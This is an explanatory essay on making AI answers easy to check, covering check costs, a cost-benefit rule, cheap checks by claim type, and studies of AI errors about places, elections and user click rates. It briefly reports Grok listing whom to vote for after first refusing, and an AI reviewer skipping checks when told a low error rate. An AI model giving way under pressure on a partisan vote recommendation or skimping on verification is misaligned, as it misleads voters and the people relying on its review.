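# Designing AI answers so that the cheapest check is obvious to the user

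## What does it mean to check an AI answer, and what makes a check cheap?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude sometimes answer factual questions incorrectly, and a wrong answer usually reads as smoothly as a right one. To tell them apart, a user has to look outside the answer, for example by consulting a map or an official register, reading the document behind a quotation, or running a piece of code. Designers can leave that search to the user or put a specific, quick test beside the answer. Researchers have studied parts of the second approach under names such as verification, reliance and source transparency. It is still unclear whether such a test leads people to check more often, and whether they then catch more errors.

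Suppose someone wants to visit a walk-in clinic on Saturday and asks an assistant where it is and when it opens. The assistant replies that the clinic is at 14 Mill Road and opens from nine to one. The reply might cite no source. It might include a small numbered link to the home page of the local health service, which runs forty clinics. Or it might include a map pin on 14 Mill Road and a link that opens the clinic's hours page at the Saturday row. All three versions make the same claim, but they leave the user different amounts of work to check it.

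A *check* is anything a user does to find out whether a claim in an AI answer is true, other than rereading the answer and judging whether it sounds plausible. Following the pin and phoning the clinic are both checks.

The *cost* of a check is the time, effort and knowledge needed to carry it out, including finding out what to do. With the bare answer, the user has to think of a test, search for the clinic, tell its own site from the directories that copy it, and find the hours. The link to the health service's home page identifies the publisher, but the user still has to find the clinic's hours. The link to the Saturday row is a *deep link*, one that opens the exact passage, record or place concerned, so the user has almost nothing left to do after clicking.

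Layout also adds to the effort of checking. He and Liu (2026), in *Seeing to Think?*, separate two properties of a source: whether its details are visible without any action, and how close they are to the sentence they support. A list at the foot of the answer is visible but far away. A card that appears when the cursor rests on a citation is close but hidden until then, and a sidebar that lines up each source with its sentence is both visible and close. Every user who checks the answer has to repeat this work. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) makes this point about scientific papers, where an author structures an argument once and each reader has to reconstruct it. With a deep link, one party finds the passage, and no one who follows the link has to search for it.

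*Diagnostic power* is how well a check reveals errors without raising false alarms. It depends on the claim as much as on the check. The map pin can reveal a wrong address but not a wrong closing time. The hours page is a good check for an ordinary Saturday but a poor one for a bank holiday weekend, unless the clinic posts its holiday hours there.

A check's *independence* is how much it relies on evidence other than what the AI used to produce the claim. If the assistant took its hours from the clinic's page, opening that page would expose a misreading, such as weekday hours copied onto Saturday, but not hours that the clinic forgot to update. Calling the clinic could expose either error. Asking the assistant "Are you sure?" takes little effort but has very little independence because, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) points out, it can return the user to the system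 that made the claim.

Together, these properties identify the *cheapest useful check*, the one that takes the least effort while still having enough diagnostic power to change what the user does. For the Saturday visitor, that is probably the hours page. The pin is quicker to check, but it wouldn't reveal the more likely mistake.

### A source, a mention of a source, and an offer to look

An answer can mention evidence without showing any. Biswas and Lin illustrate this with an invented reply about a deadline: "According to the agency's official notice, applications close Friday." The reply mentions a notice that the user cannot open. They call such wording a "verification signifier", as opposed to a link to the notice, which the user can inspect. An offer such as "Shall I check the notice?" differs from both because it gives the user a way to get evidence but doesn't yet provide any.

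For the person outside the clinic, the difference is mostly in how much effort a check takes. Phrases such as "according to official figures" or "the health service's website lists these hours" hint at where to search but otherwise help no more than the bare answer. An offer to look something up requires the user to reply and wait, and the result may be a deep link the user can check or just another sentence from the same system. Designers and auditors therefore need to count authority language, offers and links separately, especially because authority language far outnumbers links in the real conversations that Biswas and Lin examined.

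A precise reference helps a reader check an answer only if the reader can open the source. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a case that Biswas and Lin recall, lawyers gave a US federal court references to court decisions that an AI system had made up, and the court sanctioned the lawyers. A reference to a court decision looks about as specific as a reference can, but a reader could not open these decisions because they did not exist.

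### How a system attaches its sources

A *grounded answer* is one that a system generates from retrieved documents or data and shows with pointers to them. The system usually starts by turning the question into one or more queries, which it sends to a web index or a private database to get a ranked set of pages. It gives the model passages from those pages, along with the question and an instruction to cite. The model writes the reply, adding markers after sentences to cite passages, and the interface turns the markers into links. He and Liu ran their experiment on a system of this type, Perplexity's sonar-pro model, which searched the web in real time and wrote replies of about 400 words with citations in the text.

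A system can also write the answer first and then look for a source. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) started with finished answers about three news articles. They used the words of each answer, plus the name of the field it filled, as a search query. BM25, a standard formula that ranks text by the words it shares with a query, then selected the three best-matching paragraphs. This is an easy way to put a passage next to a claim, but a wrong answer puts wrong words into the query. Whichever order a system follows, a link does not establish *citation support*, which means that the cited page states or implies the claim attached to it. Designers have to test for that separately.

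A system that skips the search, or finds nothing useful, relies on what the model learned in training. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how models behave when they lack the knowledge to answer. Its benchmark, introduced in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), has 6,000 questions on 42 topics. It rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and does not penalise declining to answer. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), in November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gave wrong answers to 59% of the questions it did not answer correctly, and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol did so for 55%.

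The results page, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, defines that figure as wrong answers divided by all responses that were wrong, partial or missing, so it excludes the many questions a model gets right. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, the overall leader, gets 79% of the questions right and has a net score of 67, which implies that about 12% of all its responses are wrong. Two of Google's Gemini 4 models have the lowest rate on the page, 4%, which shows that guessing is not inevitable. The firm has also removed questions that had become too easy, so these are error rates on hard material and don't measure the chance that an AI gets a clinic's hours wrong. They do show that several of the strongest models still often give an answer when "I don't know" would have been correct.

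### When a check is worth making

A check costs something every time and pays only when the answer is wrong. A user who weighs the two should check when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance, as the user perceives it, that the answer is wrong; d is the chance that the check reveals the error; L is the loss that the user avoids by finding out; and c is the cost of the check.

Suppose that a wasted trip to the clinic would cost the user £60 in fares and lost pay, that if the hours are wrong, a check would reveal it nine times out of ten, and that the user values time at £15 an hour. A 20-second look at the hours page then costs about 8p, and a ten-minute search costs £2.50. If the user thinks there is a 5% chance that the hours are wrong, either check is worth 0.05 × 0.9 × £60, or £2.70. That is more than either one costs, though only 20p more for the search. At a 2% chance, a check is worth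 £1.08, so only the look at the hours page is worth doing.

With the same numbers, the long search is worth doing once the user thinks the chance of error is above about 4.6%, and the short look is worth doing above about 0.15%. Between those two points, a sensible user checks an answer if it comes with a deep link but not otherwise.

Formal models use similar rules. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who hands tasks to an AI and decides how hard to verify the result. Their "verification surplus" multiplies the chance of an AI error by the chance of detecting it and by the value recovered, then subtracts the cost of verifying. The value recovered is smaller than the whole loss, because a worker who finds an error still has to redo the task and may fail at it. L in the clinic example needs the same correction. If the user would have to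 spend ten minutes finding another clinic, the avoided loss drops from £60 to £57.50. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) defines the worth of a check as the Bayesian value of information, which is how much better a person can expect to choose after learning the truth. By that measure, a check that cannot change the decision is worth nothing, so someone who will walk past the clinic on Saturday anyway has no reason to look up its hours.

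The p in the rule is the user's belief about the chance of error, and that belief can be far off. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) bases its model on the assumption that, unless a task forces a check, people are more likely to check an assistant that seems less reliable. In the clinic example, if the true chance of error is 5% but the user believes it is 0.5%, the check seems to be worth only 27 pence. That is too little to justify the ten-minute search, but it is still three times the cost of the 20-second look. A very cheap check can therefore seem worthwhile even to a user who trusts the AI much more than they should, when a moderately cheap one would not.

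In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) works out how such a belief affects checking when the checker also chooses how long to look. In his main example, an error in an AI draft takes five minutes to find on average and ten to repair, while a missed error takes up 600 minutes later. The first minute of checking has roughly a one-in-five chance of finding an error that is there, and finding it saves 590 minutes. That minute therefore saves an average of about 118 minutes multiplied by the error rate, which is more than the minute spent only if more than one draft in 118, or 0.85%, is wrong. Above that threshold, a worker who knows the true error rate checks until the remaining risk has fallen to 0.85%. This takes about twelve minutes if one draft in ten is wrong and less than one minute if one in a hundred is, but in both cases 0.85% of drafts go out with an error.

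Until the model is good enough to leave unchecked, making it more accurate saves the worker time but does not improve the quality of what goes out. Making errors quicker to find does improve quality. Halving the five minutes halves both the threshold and the errors that get through. The exact result depends on the assumed link between time spent and errors found, and Lijo reports that with other detection curves, the share of errors that get through drifts. Still, the result is a decent argument for spending design effort on the check as well as on the model.

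Lijo also tested part of this on an AI reviewer, which had to check nine figures in briefs that another AI had drafted from company filings. When its instructions gave the drafter's true error rate, the reviewer missed no errors. When they gave a tenth of that rate, it made seven fewer checks per brief, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with an error. The reviewer's prompt stated the costs explicitly, so the result is evidence that the logic is coherent. It is much weaker evidence about people, who aren't given explicit costs, though experiments on cost and effort suggest that they make similar trade-offs.

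The biggest omission in the user's rule is the false alarm. A check can lead someone to throw out a right answer, which is *underreliance*, just as skipping a check can lead someone to accept a wrong one, which is *overreliance*. A fuller rule adds a second cost to the right-hand side:

p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × F

Here f is the chance that the check makes a right answer look wrong, and F is the cost of that mistake. The term matters most when errors are rare, because then nearly every answer checked is right. Irons and colleagues had 162 people judge AI answers, 30% of which were wrong, and their published averages imply that people who saw the three retrieved paragraphs rejected about 16% of the right answers. If that rate applied in the clinic example, with p = 2% and a false alarm costing £10 because the user travels to a more distant clinic, the expected cost of false alarms would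 be about £1.57. That is more than the £1.08 the check was worth, so the check would lose money even if it took no time. A plain table of opening hours should mislead far fewer people than three paragraphs of a science article, but the example shows why a check can do harm if it only makes users doubt the answer.

The money value of a user's time is also an incomplete measure of the burden of checking. *When Should Users Check?* (2025), which models when a person should inspect the work of an AI agent that acts in many steps, counts only time but notes that real decisions also depend on safety and on how reliable the agent seems. In *PA-User* (2026), a simulation of people who meet AI-generated content, each simulated user can accept an item, verify it or discard it, and every verification draws on a limited budget of effort. A tired user with a lot at stake may ignore the answer, an option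 the rule leaves out.

### How many errors a design catches

A designer cannot see p or L for each user. What a designer can count is how many wrong answers get past people. Two rates decide that. The *checking rate* is the share of answers that users check, and here the relevant share is that of wrong answers. The *detection rate* is the share of wrong answers that users recognise as wrong, and here it applies only to those who check. Multiplied together:

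share of errors caught = checking rate on wrong answers × detection rate among those who check

If users check 10% of wrong answers and recognise 70% of those as wrong, they catch 7% of all wrong answers by checking. This figure excludes mistakes that users spot from their own knowledge.

The total can't exceed the smaller factor, which here is the 10% checking rate. If better source passages helped every checker recognise every error, the total would rise only from 7% to 10%. Tripling the checking rate without changing detection would raise it to 21%. But an easier check may also detect fewer errors, which could cancel the gain from more checking.

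The experiment by Irons and colleagues indicates how large that effect can be. Correct judgments took 46 seconds on average when people had the full article, 33 seconds with the retrieved paragraphs, and 25 seconds with an AI-written explanation. At £15 an hour, the gap between slowest and fastest is worth less than 10p. The detection rates implied by the published averages differ much more: about 74% with the full article, 81% with the paragraphs, and 41% with the AI explanation. If a product replaced its link to the article with such an explanation and the checking rate rose from 10% to 15%, a dashboard would show 50% more checks, but the share of errors caught would fall from 7.4% to about 6%.

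Those detection rates come from people who had opened the supporting material, because the researchers excluded responses where participants appeared not to use it. The study can therefore estimate the second factor, how often people detect errors once they open the material, but not the first, how often they open it. Click logs record that someone opened a source, but not what that person concluded.

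A designer also can't safely multiply a detection rate measured in a laboratory by a checking rate taken from usage logs. Paid participants told to judge each answer read differently from someone glancing at a phone on the way out. The design can also change who checks. If a check takes ten minutes, the few people who do it probably care a great deal about the answer. Shortening it to one tap brings in people with less at stake, who may look for only two seconds, so the detection rate among checkers can drop even though nobody has become worse at checking. To know whether the easier design caught more errors, someone has to plant or identify wrong answers, leave users free to check or not, and count how many of those answers they reject.

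## Which check is cheapest for which kind of claim?

The link to the clinic's Saturday hours works well because the clinic sets its own hours and publishes them on one page. Some claims have no page like that, and some can be tested better than by reading a page. The table gives a sensible first check for six common kinds of claim. The times are rough estimates for a user who already knows what to do or has a link that opens the right place.

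| Claim | Cheapest useful check | Time | Errors it reveals | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A place | Map pin, then street-level photos | 10–30 seconds | The place does not exist or is somewhere else | Closure, hours, prices, events, a false history |
| A rule, date or deadline | Current page of the authority that sets it | 30 seconds to 2 minutes | An outdated or invented rule | Exceptions on other pages, changes not yet posted |
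| A quotation | Search for a few of its words in the original document | 10–60 seconds | Invented or altered wording | Nearby text that changes the meaning |
| A published paper | The record behind its DOI | 10–20 seconds | An invented paper, wrong authors or year | A real paper that does not support the claim |
| A calculation | Put the result back into the problem | 10–60 seconds | A slip in the working | A misread problem, a missing second solution |
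| A contact number | The organisation's own site, reached without the answer's link | 30–60 seconds | A wrong or fraudulent number | A number the organisation has not updated |

These pairings rest on reasoning and real cases. He and Liu's experiment tested where a source appears on the screen, and Irons and colleagues compared kinds of supporting text, but neither study compared a map pin or an official record with an ordinary citation. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes a preregistered experiment closer to the subject, in which 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas used either whatever source they preferred or an AI guide grounded in data from Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan election encyclopedia. People who had the guide rated it as accurate and trustworthy. But the reported outcomes are ratings and attitudes, not whether anyone checked a claim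 or caught an error.

### Quotations, papers, sums and phone numbers

Searching a document for five or six consecutive words of a quotation usually finds the passage, if it exists. A failed search doesn't prove the quotation is fake, because scanned pages may have no searchable text and a translated quotation won't match the original. A successful search can also mislead if the quotation leaves out context. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises a test in which NPR, the US public broadcaster, asked five chatbots whom to vote for in New York. Grok, SpaceX's chatbot, first replied, "I can't and won't tell you whom to vote for," but produced a list after a follow-up. An answer that quoted only the refusal would pass a word search of the transcript but misrepresent what happened. A link that opens the passage in context is therefore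 a better check than a box that shows only the quoted sentence.

A DOI, or digital object identifier, is a permanent code that a publisher registers for a paper. Entering it at doi.org opens the paper's page. An invented code normally produces an error message, and a code taken from another paper opens that paper's page, so the reader only has to compare the title and authors with those in the citation. The reader still needs the passage to check whether the paper supports the claim. Many genuine reports and older books have no DOI, so a missing code is poor evidence that a work is fake.

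Unlike most claims, a calculation is often something the user can check without a source. Suppose a coat costs £84 after a 30% discount, and an assistant adds 30% to the sale price and gives the original price as £109.20. Taking 30% off £109.20 leaves £76.44, so the answer is wrong. The correct answer is £120, which leaves £84 after the discount. This check is most useful where finding a result is harder than confirming it. For example, factoring 8,051 by hand takes a while, but multiplying 83 by 97 to confirm the factors takes seconds. The check can't reveal a misread problem. If the discount was really 20%, £120 would still pass, because the user would be testing it against the same wrong discount. Tests for AI-written code have a similar limit, since they cover only the cases that someone thought to include.

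Calling a phone number is a bad way to check it. If a fraudster has published a false number for a bank, the person who answers will confirm that it is the bank's. The citation may not help either, because it can lead back to the page that published the false number. A user should instead go to the bank's site using an address from a separate source, such as the one printed on a bank card. This takes half a minute longer than following a deep link in the answer, but it doesn't rely on the answer or its source.

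### Places that do not exist

Brown's BBC article *AI is sending people to places that don't exist* (2025) describes two tourists who planned to hike alone to the "Sacred Canyon of Humantay", which does not exist. Miguel Angel Gongora Meza, who runs a trekking company in Peru, overheard them, and they showed him a screenshot with a confident, vivid description of the canyon. He explained that the name combined two places with no relation to the description. Getting to a rural road near Mollepata, with no guide and no destination, had cost nearly $160 (£118), and Gongora Meza thought the mistake could have killed them. The AI Incident Database (2026), a public collection of reports about AI failures, lists the exact date as unknown and the earliest report as 29 September 2025.

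A 20-second map search costs about 8p at the £15 an hour used for the clinic. With £118 at stake, the search would be worth making if more than about one recommendation in 1,400 was invented, provided it reliably exposed invented places. The user would have to look closely at the result, because map services often return the nearest match for a name they don't hold. This name was based on real places, so someone in a hurry could mistake a pin on one of them for confirmation.

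An ordinary citation can be a worse check than a map on whether a place exists. *What is behind the rise in fake tourist attractions* (Corry, 2026) lists hot springs in Tasmania that existed only in AI-generated text. The text came from a real business, Tasmania Tours. Its owner, Scott Hennessy, told Euronews (2026) that the company had outsourced its marketing to a third party that used AI, and that some posts went public by mistake while he was abroad. An assistant could cite such a post accurately, and a user who clicked the link would find a tour operator's site describing the springs. A map normally uses other data, so it is more likely to expose the error.

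Other travel errors involve places that do exist, and a map pin does little to reveal most of them. 凤凰网's *导游行业，没救了？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the decline of tour guides, describes a mother who asked an AI for a hotel near a venue in Luoyang. It recommended one that was supposedly a 1 km walk away, but after checking in she found it was 30 km away. A walking route from the hotel to the venue would have exposed the mistake, but a pin on the hotel alone would not. In the same article, a woman drove for more than an hour to a tea garden that an AI had said was free, then had to pay 136 yuan to get in. She might have caught that error on the garden's ticket page, but not from a map route.

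Events are harder still. The OECD's *AI-Generated Misinformation Leads Tourists to Nonexistent Festival in Romania* (2026) reports that tourists turned up for a festival after ChatGPT wrongly indicated it was taking place. Which?, the UK consumer organisation, describes a woman who bought expensive train tickets to a nonexistent Christmas market at Buckingham Palace, though she had seen it in an Instagram post rather than an AI answer. Looking for the event on the venue's own calendar would have worked as a check in both cases.

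A real place can also have a false history. *What's behind the rise of the fake tourist attraction?* (Marcus, 2026) describes a supposedly historic Greek site with sculpted columns, a photogenic lake and a handful of five-star TripAdvisor reviews. It was a modern imitation in Italy that, according to Corry, charged $46 for entry. Corry recommends checking recent reviews and running a reverse image search, which finds other copies of a photo. Both can help expose an invented place, but here the five-star reviews were part of the problem. A heritage register would have been a better check on the site's age.

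### What map-grounded answers display

Google's Grounding with Google Maps feature lets Gemini models answer questions about places using Maps data. When a developer turns on the Maps tool in a request, the system returns an answer with structured data. According to VentureBeat, these data include source links, place IDs (codes for individual map entries) and citation spans, which mark the words a source is meant to support. C# Corner's *Google Brings Grounding with Google Maps to the Gemini API* adds that developers can embed an interactive panel with place details, photos and reviews, and that the underlying data include addresses and business hours.

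This covers several of the failures above. An app that requires a place ID for every recommended stop would have trouble finding one for a canyon that doesn't exist. For the Luoyang hotel, the useful fact is distance, and Google says Maps Grounding Lite, a lighter version of the service, includes routing distance and travel time. Google's *Maps Experience agent tools text attribution guidelines* also require apps to tell users that a result draws on Maps. Attribution only names the source, though, and users can check the answer more easily with the pin, the route or the listing itself.

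Grounding also makes a map pin a less independent check. A Google Maps pin is separate evidence for a café that a model recommended from memory, but not for one that the model took from Google Maps. Grounded answers should contain fewer invented places, and the remaining errors are more likely to also appear on the map, such as a café that has closed but is still listed. To catch those, the user needs to check the café's own site or call. VentureBeat reports that in Google's internal tests, using the Maps and Search tools together significantly improved the quality of responses. This result doesn't show whether users who see the panel catch more of the mistakes.

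### Sending voters to the official record

AI companies have tried official links on a large scale with voting questions. Before the 2024 US presidential election, OpenAI (2024) had ChatGPT direct people who asked where or how to vote to CanIVote.org, under an arrangement with the National Association of Secretaries of State. About 1 million responses included that referral in the month before the election. On Election Day and the day after, about 2 million more responses encouraged people who asked for results to check news sources such as the Associated Press and Reuters. Both figures are counts of messages shown, so they can't be used to work out how often people followed the advice.

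AI companies took different approaches to the 2026 midterms. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a banner that appears on Claude.ai when someone asks about registration, polling places, election dates or ballots. It sends the user to TurboVote, a service of the nonprofit Democracy Works. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) reports that by 20 October it had put Democracy Works' data into ChatGPT, with links to official sources so that people could check the details. Democracy Works (2026) compiles those data with state and local officials and covers jurisdictions of more than 5,000 people. Bernard's *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (2026) reported in June that xAI had no clear elections policy and that Microsoft did not appear to have updated its plans.

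With the banner, the voter has to leave the conversation and look up the rule. Putting good data in the answer saves that work and should make the answer more accurate, but gives the voter less reason to click. The two companies' statements include no click figures, so they don't show the size of this trade-off. The audience may also have been small. Wilkins (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, cites a late October Pew Research Center survey in which 8% of US voters said they had used a chatbot to look up ballot information.

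*AI and Elections* (2026), an independent audit by the US nonprofit States United, graded 497 AI answers from September and October 2025 and 402 from January and February 2026. The share with a factual error fell from 8.2% for ChatGPT and 6.9% for Google AI to zero for both. The second round covered fewer states and a wider range of questions, so the two rounds aren't directly comparable, but finding no factual errors in 402 answers is still good news.

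ChatGPT did less well on links, mentioning the state's election site in only 39.4% of its answers in the second round. The share was 88.2% for questions about where to find the closest polling place and 33.6% for all other questions. States United's explanation is that the assistant could not match a voter's address to a precinct, so it had to send the voter to the state's lookup tool. People were therefore less likely to get the official link when the assistant gave them an answer to check than when it had no answer of its own.

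Around 2 February 2026, Google AI began to replace its written summaries of election topics with plain lists of links, which allows an accidental before-and-after comparison. The average number of links per response rose from 3.7 to 9.6, while the share of responses that mentioned a state election site fell from 55.6% to zero. The zero overstates the loss, because the lists contained an average of 1.6 state government links when no account was signed in. But no text identified the official page, so a voter has to work out which of nearly ten links to open.

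An official link can also open an old page. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni asked six assistants 15 practical questions about each of ten states in June 2026. They judged 12% of the English answers to be outdated or inaccurate. The states all had recent rule changes or disputes, so the national rate may be lower. For Arizona voters who needed to fix a signature that officials could not match, every model except Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the deadline as five business days after the election. A temporary law had changed the limit to five calendar days, which moved the deadline for the election on Tuesday 3 November from Tuesday 10 November to Sunday 8 November. An official page from an earlier election could have confirmed the wrong deadline. For this reason, de la Fuente and colleagues urge officials to look for outdated pages and PDFs that are still online.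 A link to a deadline should therefore open a page that shows the year of the election.

The number and type of citations also didn't indicate which answers were right. The two most accurate models in that study were GPT-5.5, which gave 867 citations, 95% of them to government sources, and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which gave 2,648, 38% of them to government sources. An answer with a government link could still fail to match the government's rule. A lack of citations was a bad sign, though, since only about a third of answers without them were complete.

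Errors persisted into the autumn. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reported for NPR on a study by the Dewey Square Group, a consultancy, for a nonprofit. In October, according to Bot Mutiny, 13.9% of the answers to questions about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have misled a voter. Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time in three, and ChatGPT one time in ten. Claude once gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones, an error that the state's own page would expose. Anthropic objected that part of the testing went through its developer interface, where some safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that its own comparison had found the web and developer versions similar.

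These audits all graded answers and links but did not follow voters, so we don't know what share of people opened an official page and noticed that the answer's deadline was wrong.

### When splitting an answer creates a cheap check

When a conclusion depends on a recorded fact, stating that fact separately gives the user a quick way to check the answer. For example, no one records whether a hotel is "convenient for the show," but a user with a map can refute "This hotel is 1 km from the venue" in seconds. The mother in Luoyang needed only the claim about distance to reject the advice that the hotel was convenient.

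The best fact to check is often one that much of the answer depends on. A guide to someone's ballot may contain dozens of statements about candidates, but many of them are useless if the guide has the wrong congressional district. In the *Washington Post*'s review of 3,000 AI-generated voter guides, as Wilkins summarises it, chatbots failed to find the district for an exact address 48% of the time, and 22% of the districts they gave were wrong. If both figures describe the same set of attempts, about 11% of attempts produced a wrong district. One address lookup on an official site would expose that error and save the voter from checking candidates in a race they can't vote in.

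Splitting can also improve the answer itself. Utah asks mail voters for a four-digit identification number, but officials can still count a ballot without it by verifying the signature. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked the models directly about this rule, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature option. When the requirement came up in answers to broader questions, only 4 of 9 did. Asking again about one detail can bring out an exception that a general answer leaves out, though it isn't an independent check.

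A long answer needs more than one check. If an itinerary makes ten separate claims and each has a 98% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 82%. Confirming that the first stop exists removes little of that risk unless the other stops depend on it. A user with time for one check should pick the claim that would do the most damage if wrong, even if another claim has a more convenient link.

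### Syntheses, advice, forecasts and absences

Looking up facts cannot settle some answers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a Los Angeles voter named Taylor, who asked Claude how to help stop the Republican Spencer Pratt from reaching the second round of the mayoral election. Claude advised voting for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over Nithya Raman. The advice depends partly on facts that Taylor could confirm on an official page, such as who is on the ballot and how many candidates advance. It also depends on a forecast of how close Pratt was to the top two and a judgment about which vote would do more to keep him out. Taylor could reject the advice if one of the facts were wrong, but confirming them all wouldn't show that it was good. The result didn't show that either, because Bass and Raman both advanced and her vote may have made no difference.

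Users can usually check a forecast against its source, but this confirms only that the assistant copied it correctly. In the study that McQue reported, chatbots commonly cited the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi when asked who was winning a race. Opening the market takes a few seconds and would expose a misquoted price, but it can't show whether a candidate's 70% chance is accurate. The election result can't show this either, since a candidate with a 70% chance should lose three times in ten. Users would need a long record of similar forecasts to see whether events given a 70% chance happened about 70% of the time, and few will look that up for one question.

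Syntheses may also be wrong because of what they leave out. De la Fuente and colleagues found that 16% of the English answers were right at the core but incomplete or unclear, for instance omitting a deadline or the option of a provisional ballot. Checking each claim in such an answer won't reveal a missing step. To find it, the user has to go through the official list of steps and check that the answer includes each one. The same problem arises when a research summary accurately cites five real papers but ignores ten that disagree.

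ChatGPT's lists of people running for governor were incomplete in 88.9% of States United's queries, although the candidates it named were real. Looking up each name would have confirmed those candidates without revealing that others were missing. A user could have quickly spotted the omissions by comparing the list with the state's filing record, but the assistants almost never linked to that record for these questions and relied heavily on Wikipedia instead.

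The filing record is meant to contain every candidate, so it offers a quick check on claims that something does not exist, such as "no one else is running". Without a complete register, a single counterexample still refutes such a claim, but a search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence for it. Suppose a user thinks it equally likely that a study on some question does or doesn't exist. If a quick search would find an existing study 60% of the time, an empty result lowers the chance that one exists from 50% to about 29%. If a register would list it 99% of the time, an empty result lowers the chance to about 1%. For "no other candidate has filed", an assistant can link to the filing list. For "no study has looked at this", it can usually offer only the databases and search terms it used, so that the user can judge how thorough the search was.

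## How often do people check AI answers now?

Researchers have not yet measured how many wrong AI answers people check in everyday use. They would need to know which answers were wrong and see everything each user did afterwards, including offline checks such as phoning a clinic. The available studies count clicks, chat replies or survey answers, and the apparent rate of checking ranges from 1% to 95% depending on which of these a study counts.

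### Clicks on search pages

Google often places an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, above its ordinary search results, with links to some of its sources. Pew Research Center's analysis of how people use Google's AI summaries draws on the browsing records of 900 US adults, who had agreed to install tracking software, to estimate how often people open those links. In March 2025 the participants made 68,879 different Google searches, 18% of which produced a summary. On pages with a summary, they clicked a link inside it in 1% of visits and an ordinary result in 8%. On pages without one, they clicked an ordinary result in 15% of visits. Since 88% of the summaries cited at least three sources, a shortage of links doesn't explain the 1%.

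The centre inferred these clicks from a timed list of the addresses each person visited. In April it repeated every search to collect the links on the first page, and it counted a click if the next address the person had visited matched one of those links. This method misses clicks on pages that Google showed in March but not in April, and clicks on a summary's fourth or later source. It can also overcount clicks on summaries, because a click on a page that appeared in both the summary and the ordinary results was counted as a click on the summary.

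The gap between 8% and 15% probably reflects differences in what people searched for as well as the effect of summaries on clicking. Google produced a summary for 60% of searches that began with a question word but only 8% of one- or two-word searches. Someone who types the name of a bank probably wants the bank's site and will click through to it whether or not there is a summary.

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, ran a randomised experiment with 1,065 US adults, who let a Chrome extension track their searches for two weeks in early 2026. The extension hid every AI Overview from 374 of them, picked at random, and moved the other results up to fill the gap, while 396 saw Google as usual. Google produced an overview for about 42% of searches. On those searches, people who saw the overview made 0.38 clicks to outside websites per search, compared with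 0.61 for people who didn't see it. The share of searches with no outside click was 72% with the overview and 54% without. On searches where Google produced no overview, the two groups clicked about equally often, which supports the conclusion that the overviews caused the difference.

The relative drop in clicks was similar in the two studies. In Pew Research Center's data, people clicked in about 9% of visits with a summary, counting clicks inside the summary, which was 40% less often than without one. The drop in the experiment was 38%. The click rate itself was higher in the experiment, where 28% of searches with an overview led to an outside click. Part of the reason is probably that the extension recorded every click as it happened. Agarwal and Sen also admitted only people who browsed a good deal on a desktop computer.

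Many of the extra clicks in the group without overviews probably came from people reading the answer for the first time, since someone who wants a clinic's hours has to open a page to find them when there is no overview. The experiment therefore doesn't show that overviews stopped people from checking. A better measure of checking is how often people who saw an overview opened its sources, but the experiment didn't count those clicks separately from other outside clicks on the page.

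A third group of 295 people got AI Mode, Google's chat version of search, for all their queries. They made 0.36 clicks to outside sites per session, compared with 0.52 per search for people using ordinary Google, even though one session could include several questions. Many of them left the study or found ways around the extension, so Agarwal and Sen treat this result as exploratory.

Low click rates could mean that most searchers have no reason to doubt what they read. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, gave people a reason to check by asking 12 undergraduates to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems, as of July 2025. They did not mention the references to the students. ChatGPT had the highest rates, with students hovering over references about 22% of the time and clicking them about 12% of the time. Average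 satisfaction was above four out of five for most systems, and it was high even for Qwen, whose references the researchers had scored lowest for accuracy.

The paper's main text doesn't specify whether those rates are per answer or per reference. ChatGPT gave an average of 9.5 references per answer, so a 12% rate could mean about one click per answer or a click in about one answer in eight. The questions included why leaves change colour in the fall, which some students could have answered from memory. The study had only 12 participants, so it is weak evidence that asking people to judge accuracy doesn't get them to open most sources.

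### What click counts miss

The log entry is the same whether someone opens the clinic's page from an AI answer to check the Saturday hours, book an appointment, look for parking or read about the staff. It is also the same when someone with a shopping question opens a page to buy something.

Surveys suggest that many people who click links in AI answers want to read more. *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (Reuters Institute, 2026) reports a survey of people in 27 countries and territories about why they click through from chatbots to news stories. The most common reason, which 51% gave, was wanting more detail. Chatbot users were more likely than users of search engines or social media to say they wanted to verify the news or find out more about its source, so some of these clicks are checks.

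People can also check an answer without clicking a source. A user may already know a clinic's hours, phone to confirm them, or open the clinic's site from a bookmark. They may also run a second search, which Pew Research Center would record as continuing to search Google. About two-thirds of all searches in Pew's data ended with the person going elsewhere on Google or leaving without clicking a result, and an unknown share of those people were checking something.

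Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, asked 1,000 US adults who used AI at least monthly how they verify its answers. The most common methods included looking up more information online, reviewing the sources the AI provided, and seeing what other people had written about the topic. Counts of source clicks capture only the second of these, so they may miss a sizable share of checking.

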